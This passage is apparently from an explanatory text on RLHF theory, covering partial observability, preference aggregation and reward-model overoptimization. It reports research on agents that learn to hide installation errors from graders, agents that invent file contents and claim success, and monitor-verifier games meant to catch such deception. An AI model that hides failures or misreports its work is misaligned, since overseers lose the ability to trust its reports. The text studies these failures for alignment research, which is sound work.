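If the estimate goes from 0.3 to 0.5, stays there for a step, falls to 0.2 and ends at 0.9, the rewards are the changes at each step: +0.2, 0, −0.3 and +0.7. They total 0.6, as they would for any path from 0.3 to 0.9, and padding that leaves the estimate unchanged adds no reward. The shares of reward that DPO assigns to tokens are also changes of this kind. If the last estimate matches the final verdict, the policy has the same goal as before but gets earlier feedback on which steps helped.

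A lab can estimate $\hat V$ by having the model finish a solution many times from the same point and counting how often it gets the right answer. This takes little human effort if a program checks the answers. Human graders would have to judge 320 extra replies for a single solution if the model made 16 attempts from each of 20 points. Step scoring therefore suits mathematics and code better than it suits replies that people must judge, such as a tactful explanation of why antibiotics won't help.

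Labeling each step can also settle a question that outcome labels leave open. Pitis points out that it is unclear whether people should compare episodes by what happened or by what could have happened. Suppose two coding agents both fix a bug, but one first deletes a folder that had no backup and turns out not to matter. Both would get the same outcome label. Someone labeling each step can mark the deletion as a mistake if they know there was no backup.

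## What if the grader cannot see everything the agent did?

A grader may never find out that a coding agent deleted a folder. Reinforcement learning theory has long dealt with missing information, but usually the agent is the one missing it. In a partially observable Markov decision process, a robot with a dirty camera may not know where it is, but its reward still depends on its actual location. With a human grader, the agent may know exactly what it did, but its reward depends on what the grader saw and concluded.

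Lang and Forré (2025) describe an early case in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was in front of the ball but not holding it. Today's assistants do far more that users don't see. A user who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't read the web pages the chatbot found, and few people will check a log that runs to thousands of lines.

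### The return as it looks to the grader

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns in this situation. Let $\tau$ be everything that happens in an episode and $G(\tau)$ its true return, by the grader's own values. The grader sees only an observation $O(\tau)$, such as a log file. From an observation $o$ they form a belief $B(\tau' \mid o)$, the probability they give to each episode $\tau'$ that might have produced it. These probabilities make up the belief matrix $B$, with a row for every observation and a column for every episode. The return as it looks to the grader is then

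$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

When the grader compares two episodes, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. A lab that assumes the grader saw everything will therefore fit its reward model to $G_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues prove this for deterministic observations, where the same episode always produces the same observation. With unlimited data, RLHF favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which they call $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, rather than the one with the highest true average, $J(\pi)$. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same comparisons.

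These assumptions are generous to the grader, who has fixed values and calculates expected returns correctly. The grader's only handicap is a limited view.

### An installation with a missing log line

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, software that lets programs use the graphics card for general computing. The user sees only the log. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so the log shows a successful installation but not a failed one.

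The drivers are worth 1 to the user and CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA is worth $-5$, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$, which is 1 in the table below. When the log ends after the drivers, the user assigns probability $h$ to a hidden failure and $1-h$ to the agent having stopped without trying CUDA.

| After installing the drivers | What the log adds | True return | Return as it looks to the user |
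|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| The agent stops | Nothing | 1 | $1 - 6h$ |
| CUDA fails and the agent logs the error | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | Nothing | −5 | $1 - 6h$ |

Hiding a failure scores higher than admitting it when $1 - 6h > -4$, or $h < 5/6$. A user who is 80% sure that the agent is hiding something will still give the silent log −3.8, slightly more than the −4 for an honest error message. In general, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$. If the user disliked hidden errors more, with $r = 5$, a suspicion of 50% would remove the incentive to hide failures.

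Now suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that $h$ is also 50%.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True average, $J$ | Average as it looks, $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy logs errors, but RLHF selects the one that hides them. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in a simulation of this task with different values of $h$ and $r$, the agents switched between the two policies exactly where the formula predicts.

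More suspicion from the user would fix this case, but it doesn't help when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is 10%, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, while trying CUDA with honest logging is worth −2.5. But if $h$ is 90%, stopping looks to the user as if it is worth −4.4, because the user suspects a hidden failure. RLHF then selects the attempt with honest logging, even though it is worth less than stopping, because its log shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. Lowering $h$ doesn't lead the agent to stop either. Hiding errors always looks better to the user than stopping, since a failed attempt leaves the same silent log as stopping and some attempts succeed.

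Lang and colleagues show that sometimes the user cannot get the best behavior even by choosing scores strategically. Suppose an agent can look up the answers for a form, guess them, or leave the form blank, and the user sees only whether it submitted the form. Looking up the answers is best, but occasionally the search fails and the form stays blank. If the user scores submitted forms higher, guessing earns the most because it always produces a submitted form, and if the user scores blank forms higher, the agent leaves the form blank.

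### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The two failures in the CUDA example have names. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of an episode as the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error as the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\big(0,\, G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big)$$

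Averaging over the episodes that a policy produces gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if both its average overestimation error and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher. Hiding errors shows deceptive inflation relative to honest logging at 50% suspicion, since its overestimation error averages 1.5 and that of honest logging is zero.

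A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the other policy but a lower true return. It sacrifices too much return to give the grader a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The pointless attempt to install CUDA is another example.

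They prove, as their main theorem, that if observations are deterministic, these are the only ways for RLHF to go wrong in this model. Suppose $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$, and $\pi^*$ is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof starts from the fact that $\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ for every policy. Writing this out for both policies and subtracting gives

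$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]$$

Both brackets on the right are positive because each policy beats the other on its own measure, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive. The policy shows deceptive inflation if the $\bar E^+$ bracket is positive and overjustification if the $\bar E^-$ bracket is positive. For the policy that hides errors, the equation is $1.5 + 0 = 1 + 0.5$.

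*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look optimal only if the grader's errors raise its estimated return, relative to the best policy's, by at least the difference between their true returns.

"Deceptive" here describes an effect and does not imply intention. The definition covers both a policy that reasons about its grader and one that has only learned that a certain instruction tends to come before high scores.

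A limited view also doesn't have to cause harm. If the grader knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. A user who knew that the agent always hides errors would treat every silent log as a failure and value the policy at 3, its true value. But annotators often judge the output of an earlier policy. If that policy never hid errors, an accurate annotator would have $h = 0$, and a reward model trained on their judgements of the logs would value the policy that hides errors at 6. The annotator's accurate beliefs about the old policy would then give the new one the strongest possible incentive to hide its errors.

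### Correcting for what the grader believes

If a lab knew the belief matrix, it could look for a reward function that explains the grader's choices given what the grader believed. Lang and colleagues tried this on the CUDA task and on a similar one, in which an agent installs Python and may then install the numerical package NumPy.

By default, the log shows a NumPy error but not a success. The agent can choose a detailed log that proves success, but it annoys the user. Relative to stopping after Python, a success with the default log is worth 5, a success with the detailed log is worth 4, and a failure is worth −1. If the chance of success is 50%, the best policy is to attempt NumPy with the default log, which is worth 2 on average.

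If the user is 90% sure that a silent log means success, doing nothing appears to be worth 4.5, and the agent stops after Python. If the user is only 10% sure, a silent log appears to be worth 0.5, and the agent accepts the penalty for producing the detailed log. The correction divides the apparent value by the user's probability that silence means success. Both $4.5/0.9$ and $0.5/0.1$ give 5, the true value of a quiet success.

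The table shows what simulated agents learned with $r = 1$, where $r$ in the NumPy task is the cost of the detailed log.

| Task, chance of success, and user's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected for the user's beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50%; hidden failure with probability 50% | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10%; hidden failure with probability 90% | Try CUDA and log errors | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
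| NumPy, 50%; success with probability 90% | Stop after Python | Try quietly | Try quietly |
| NumPy, 50%; success with probability 10% | Try with the detailed log | Try quietly | Try quietly |

The correction led to the best policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary RLHF never did. But the algorithm knew the simulated user's beliefs exactly, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. In both CUDA cases, more than one reward function fits all the feedback.

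This happens because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Suppose users who see a success think there is an 80% chance that the agent was logging errors and a 20% chance that it was set to hide them. From their choices, we can then infer only the weighted average value of the two. Both reward functions in the table below predict the same choices.

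| | True reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs, with errors set to be logged | 10 | 5 |
| CUDA installs, with errors set to be hidden | 10 | 30 |
| Average under the user's belief | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the policy that logs errors | 3.5 | 1 |
| Value of the policy that hides errors | 3 | 13 |

An agent trained on the alternative reward function would hide errors, and more comparisons of logs could not show that this function is wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines the return function up to a constant and a set of differences that they call the ambiguity. A difference $G'$ belongs to this set if it comes from rewards for individual states and averages to zero under every row of the belief matrix. Here $G'$ is −5 for one kind of success and +20 for the other, so its average is $0.8 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times 20 = 0$. When the grader sees everything, only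 the constant remains undetermined. In one of their examples, some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than the one ordinary RLHF would choose.

The NumPy task has no ambiguity, even though its silent log also has two explanations. From other logs, a learner can find the penalty for an error and the value of Python followed by an error, and so calculate the value of stopping after Python. It can then use the silent log to work out the value of a quiet success. This works because the same states appear in several episodes. If a whole reply is one action, there are no shared states to compare. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions, two of which look the same, where a reward function can fit the feedback and still rank the worst action first.

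The lab also has to know the grader's beliefs fairly accurately. When there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But suppose the lab thinks the NumPy user's belief is 20% when it is really 10%. The lab will calculate the value of a quiet success as $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, and the agent will go back to the detailed log.

Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a computer, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about features instead. For an evaluator of computer code, the features might be validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security flaws. Each feature has a true strength in a given piece of code and a strength that the evaluator believes it has. The score is the sum of the believed strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator values that feature.

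If the evaluator never notices a security flaw, the scores can't show how much they dislike one, and a reward function that favours flaws fits the feedback perfectly. Now suppose they notice a flaw in one program and score it −2, but miss the same flaw in an otherwise identical program and score it 4. If the lab knows what the evaluator noticed, it can work out that a flaw lowers the score by 6 and correct the second program's score to −2. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about the examples can be combined to reproduce the true features of everything the agent might do.

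The lab still needs to know what the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré suggest using a large language model's internal features in place of a list of human concepts. This would work if a linear formula could translate the model's features into the evaluator's, both those the agent's behavior actually has and those the evaluator believes it has. They propose this for future experiments and did not test it.

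### Do people approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

People can also miss things in plain view if they have too little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage, and they were shown the model's argument for its answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the other task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

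| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three. Evaluators found the invented evidence in the trained model's arguments more convincing than the original model's evidence, which was sometimes irrelevant. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. The students spent slightly longer on its programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) but made more mistakes.

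These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. We therefore can't use the original study to estimate how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

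*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives separate evidence that a model can become less honest while winning more approval. After RLHF, the share of a model's replies with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of marketplace questions, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

Agents that use tools are a closer match to the CUDA example. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents with broken tools and requests for unavailable files. Some agents invented the contents of a file they couldn't download, saved the result and told the user the download had worked. The theory predicts this behaviour, but the tests don't show that a grader's limited view caused it.

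At least some false reports occur because the agent lacks information too. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and agents that were told about the failure reported it honestly. In Lang and colleagues' model, the agent knows that CUDA failed and the user doesn't, whereas in these cases the agent often didn't know about the failure either.

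### Giving the grader a better view

The simplest fix is to record errors where the agent can't alter or remove them. This solves the CUDA problem, but someone then has to read a longer log.

A lab could instead check a random sample of episodes in full. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for the best mix of expensive full evaluations and cheap partial ones. In their example, with $h$ at 50%, a hidden failure scores −2 if nobody checks it and −5 if somebody does, while an honest error message scores −4. Hiding a failure scores worse on average than reporting it only if the lab checks more than two thirds of the silent logs. If the lab checked 5%, it would have to subtract more than 37 extra points for every hidden failure it found. A penalty that large would make false accusations very damaging.

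The lab can get more from the same sample by training a reward model on the full record of each checked episode, including the agent's commands. If the reward model learns to recognise the instruction that discards errors, it can detect that instruction in every episode. Full checks also reduce the ambiguity, because a grader who sees the instruction can say whether a successful installation is worth more with or without it.

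Li and colleagues train a second language model, the monitor, to find deception in the full record. A separate verifier, also a language model in practice, checks each accusation. When the verifier accepts an accusation, the monitor gains reward and the agent loses reward. In the CUDA example, a failure scores 2 points more when the agent hides it, so a penalty of more than 2 points would remove the incentive to hide it if the monitor caught every case. If the monitor caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points.

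Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect, the fine is large enough and some truly optimal policy is honest, then the monitor reports accurately and the agent doesn't deceive at any equilibrium of this game. The result still holds if the verifier makes errors, as long as they are small enough that a correct report scores higher than an incorrect one. In experiments with small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-play tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative, and it also worked when the monitor was weaker than the agent. But the proof assumes that the record contains the evidence and that the verifier can recognise it, an ability the human grader lacked.

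Software can also help people judge what they see, for example by criticising an answer, writing tests or splitting a task into smaller parts. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested such tools on subtle, misleading errors, where evaluators need the most help. *RLHS* (2025) proposes waiting to collect feedback until people have seen the simulated consequences of acting on an AI system's advice. The paper is about people who mispredict those consequences, but delayed feedback can also help when a failure is hidden. A user who tries to run a CUDA program the next day would discover that it doesn't work, though they might never discover a security flaw.

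The grader could also ask the agent what happened. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, adding a sentence to the prompt to give the agent a way to report a failure cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten. This is easy and worth doing, but it shows only that agents will often admit a failure when they have a clear way to do so. If a lab then trains the agent on scores from people who can't check its answers, the agent can make those answers look good, just as it can with anything else the grader observes. Lang and colleagues note that getting a model to reveal what it knows is an unsolved problem.

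## Is there one reward function behind people's judgements?

Graders who see everything the agent did can still disagree. A lab can treat their choices as evidence of a single reward function only under strong assumptions. An annotator who sees the same pair of replies again must choose the same way, apart from random noise. Preferences must be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. One scale of scores must fit the whole population. The lab must also know the link function, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability of choosing one reply over the other. The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic link.

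### What comparisons can reveal

When all of this holds, enough comparisons give the gap between any two scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole episodes determine the return of every possible episode, up to a shared constant. A policy that is optimal for the recovered returns is therefore also optimal for the true ones.

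The result depends on annotators making mistakes, because how often they pick the worse reply shows how close the two replies are. An annotator who always picked the better reply, even when it was only slightly better, would reveal the order of the replies but not how far apart they are.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that knowing how people rank outcomes may not be enough to choose an action when outcomes involve chance. Suppose everyone prefers a good outcome to a middling one and a middling one to a bad one, and the agent can either take the middling outcome or toss a coin between good and bad. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these preferences and make the coin toss worth −0.25 on average. Scores of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit just as well but make it worth +0.25. More comparisons of the three outcomes would never settle whether to toss the coin.

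Noisy choices don't help if the lab assumes the wrong link. In another of their examples, annotators choose good over middling 70% of the time, middling over bad 80%, and good over bad 90.3%. A logistic link fits these figures, but so does one that rises in a straight line until the reward gap reaches 0.3, then continues about half as steeply. The last column shows what each link implies for a gamble with a 61% chance of the good outcome and a 39% chance of the bad one.

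| Link | Good | Middling | Bad | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Bent line | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 |

An agent should refuse the gamble under the logistic link and accept it under the other link. In this example, the links disagree only when the chance of the good outcome is between 60% and 62%. If annotators never made mistakes, the links could disagree at any probability.

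A chatbot that writes a single reply can avoid the problem if it only has to find the top-scoring reply, because it can then choose that reply with certainty. But the sizes of the gaps between scores matter when there is a KL penalty, or when an agent runs commands with uncertain results.

### When majorities run in a circle

Suppose three annotators rank three corrections of the user who wants antibiotics for a cold.

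| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blunt | Gentle | Detailed |
| Ben | Gentle | Detailed | Blunt |
| Chloe | Detailed | Blunt | Gentle |

Each of them is consistent, but two of the three prefer blunt to gentle, two prefer gentle to detailed, and two prefer detailed to blunt. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because blunt would have to score higher than itself. If the lab compares every pair equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

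The fitted scores change if some kinds of reply come up more often than others. Suppose half the candidates are blunt, a quarter are detailed and a quarter are gentle. Detailed replies then get the highest score, because they beat the most common kind. Training makes detailed replies more common, and if the lab draws its next comparisons from the new policy, gentle replies score highest, followed by blunt ones in a later round. The reward appears to drift although nobody's preferences have changed. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on how often each response appeared in the comparisons.

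It is hard to say how common circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) are among people who judge chatbots. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that learns a ranking and a circular part separately, but the researchers tested it on circles they had constructed from existing ratings. For judge models, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circular verdicts in 4.7% of tests with GPT-4o and 15.3% with Gemini 2.5. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found fewer circles in the more capable ones. A circle matters less if another reply beats every reply in it.

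### Annotators who want different things

A single score can mislead even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

A chatbot can respond to the claim that antibiotics cure colds by agreeing, correcting it gently or correcting it bluntly. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses in that order, while the other 40% rank the gentle correction first, the blunt one second and agreement last. The lab compares each pair of responses equally often.

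| Reply | Preferred to the other two by | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 60% and 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Gentle correction | 40% and 100% | 70% | +0.31 |
| Blunt correction | 40% and 0% | 20% | −1.24 |

The gentle correction gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators would rather have agreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted scores always rank replies by their average win rate against the others. This average is known as the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule.

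This happens because the best fit must match each reply's average win rate. Under the fitted scores, the gentle correction beats agreement 58% of the time and beats the blunt correction 82% of the time. The true rates are 40% and 100%, but both pairs average 70%.

When the only possible replies were agreement and correction, the policy agreed with the user 94% of the time at an optimisation strength of 10. Suppose the base policy still corrects the user 80% of the time, but half of its corrections are now gentle and half are blunt. With the new scores, the optimised policy gives the gentle correction about 98% of the time. Adding a reply that nobody ranks first has switched the policy from usually agreeing to usually correcting. That is good for the user's health here, but the arithmetic would be the same if the compromise were the false reply.

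Agreement scores highest again if the blunt correction makes up less than a fifth of the candidates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this dependence on how often an answer appears is a particular problem for language models, which can produce many near-copies of the same answer. The number of paraphrases in the data can then affect which answer wins.

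They also point out that developers often take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This ranks replies by how many contests they win (the Copeland rule), so agreement comes first with two wins out of two. The same annotators' opinions therefore produce opposite winners depending on whether developers take this vote, which looks like routine data cleaning.

Annotators who understood the Borda count could exploit it. If slightly more than a third of those who favour agreement falsely ranked the gentle correction last, agreement would win under this rule too.

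Comparisons also don't measure how strongly people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are wealthy and lose 1 point of value from the distraction, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of users would prefer the answer without it. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4, but every user's preference would be the same. So no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

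One experiment used a well-known dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. It tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to break its safety rules.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
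| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores and a cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a distribution of scores for each reply, and the cautious rule scores the reply by the low end of that distribution. A reply that is very helpful by one standard and harmful by the other therefore gets a low score. This halved the failures, even though the model had no information about which standard each annotator had used.

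### How much do people disagree?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets that kept every annotator's answer. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, excluding cases where people had only slight preferences. Most disagreements were about matters such as length, format or what an unclear request meant. Errors in the replies played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The reward models they tested favoured one reply about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual answer.

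How much people disagree depends on the subject. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and agreement was higher on law than on the arts. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which covers emotional conversations, two annotators agreed on the better reply only 57.6% of the time, and one pair of annotators agreed no more often than expected by chance.

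Some of the apparent disagreement between people may come from individuals judging inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and favoured the same reply 68% of the time. The sample is small, but the result suggests that annotators may disagree with themselves about as often as experts disagree with each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labs should check whether an annotator has a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's.

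People also use numerical rating scales differently. The three raters in *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gave average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, and their agreement was close to zero after allowing for chance. Comparisons remove the effect of a generous or harsh rater. They also produced more agreement than ratings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements. But comparisons don't measure on a common scale how strongly different people feel, as the Pell Grant example shows.

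### A policy that no rival beats

One response is to stop looking for a score. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The von Neumann winner is the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

No rival beats this policy more than half the time. Such a policy always exists if it can choose its replies at random. With Ana, Ben and Chloe, it gives the blunt, gentle and detailed corrections a third of the time each. A rival that is always blunt ties with the blunt replies, beats the gentle ones two times in three and beats the detailed ones one time in three. Counting a tie as half a win, the rival wins half the time on average.

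The von Neumann winner also changes smoothly as the mix of annotators changes. If people like Ana make up 36% of annotators and the other two groups 32% each, the blunt correction gets a slightly higher Bradley-Terry score than the others. Without a KL penalty, ordinary RLHF would then give blunt corrections every time. The von Neumann winner would give blunt and detailed corrections 36% of the time each and gentle ones 28%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that this kind of solution reflects diverse preferences better.

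To train towards this policy, they replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two replies and predicts which one people would prefer. The policy and a rival each write a reply, and the policy's reward is the predicted chance that its reply wins. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the rival is a blend of the current policy and the base policy, so the lab doesn't have to store every earlier version. They prove that a simplified version converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty.

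In a summarisation test, another language model judged one Nash-MD policy's summaries better than an RLHF policy's about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this is not a fair comparison, because the two methods relied on different learned models. Later work has mostly changed the algorithm or the game. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) seeks the same Nash equilibrium with a different training method, while *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has the two policies move in sequence.

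A win rate doesn't measure how good a reply is on its own. A win rate of 55% could mean that the reply is excellent or that its rival is terrible. A lab can't use win rates to decide whether a reply is good enough to show a user, or add them up over a long task as it would add up rewards. The reward for a given reply also changes during training because the rival changes, even if people's preferences stay fixed.

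The von Neumann winner doesn't protect minorities either. When 60% of annotators prefer agreement to either correction, it agrees with the user every time. Adding near-copies of the blunt correction can't change that, which is an advantage over the Borda count, but the other 40% never get the response they prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving groups influence in proportion to their size instead.

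### When one score is good enough

A single score can still be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank replies by their average value to people if disagreement acts like random noise that is equally large for every reply. The voting rule that the lab has unintentionally adopted also matters little when nearly everyone agrees, for example in preferring a working program to a broken one.

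A lab can also reduce disagreement by telling annotators what to look for. In the jailbreak experiment, the text of the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated scores when all annotators judged helpfulness, and 77% when they all judged harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two groups, the figure fell to 53%. Clear instructions let a reward model learn a more definite standard, though the lab still has to choose it.

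People may broadly accept a shared standard. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and found that they largely agreed with the company's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some of the rules where people disagreed. But people who agree with a document in general may still disagree about particular replies. When OpenAI built scoring rubrics from the public's views, it noted that different populations and different ways of combining their answers lead to different scores. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about written constitutions for AI systems, since someone has to combine people's principles to write one and then decide what to do when the principles conflict.

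Another option is to give each person their own reward function. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) reviews a common design that describes every reply by a small set of shared features and learns how much each user values them. This puts the user's identity into the state. The approach works only if the user's choices are fairly stable, and current reward models aren't very good at predicting which reply suits a particular user. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model picked that reply 75.94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

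Better personalisation would not always be an improvement. A reward model that perfectly matched each person in the antibiotics example would reward the chatbot for telling 60% of them that antibiotics cure colds. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a preference dataset meant to represent a wider range of people. It treats the ability to learn diverse preferences as a useful intermediate step, but does not recommend that a model follow all of them.

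## What happens when a learned copy of the grader is optimised hard?

A frozen reward model provides the fixed reward function that reinforcement learning theory assumes, but it copies the annotators' judgement from only a limited sample of text. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever text the reward model scores highest.

### Errors away from the training data

The reward model learns which features were associated with annotators preferring one of the base policy's replies over another. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. This does little harm while answers stay near their usual length, but training eventually makes them longer than any the annotators saw. The score keeps rising even though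 the extra length no longer helps.

Even on familiar text, a reply with a very high score is likely to be partly good and partly lucky. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of any gain in score that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When true quality and the learned grader's error vary equally, half the gain in score is a real gain in quality. With this kind of error, quality still rises with the score, but by less. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the grader's training data, as they do with response length.

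Labs usually test reward models by their accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the base policy's replies contains an invented reference, and that the reward model overrates those replies by 3 points. It ranks all other replies correctly and gives them nearly equal scores. Only 0.2% of random pairs include an overrated reply, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. Yet the best policy under a KL penalty would include invented references in 2% of its replies at an optimisation strength $\beta$ of 1, and in 89% at a strength of 3. The accuracy test counts each kind of reply as often as the base policy writes it, but optimisation multiplies that frequency by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, and this factor is largest for overrated replies.

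### Which behaviours become more common?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this into an exact rule. Let $g(x,y)$ measure some behaviour, for instance 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

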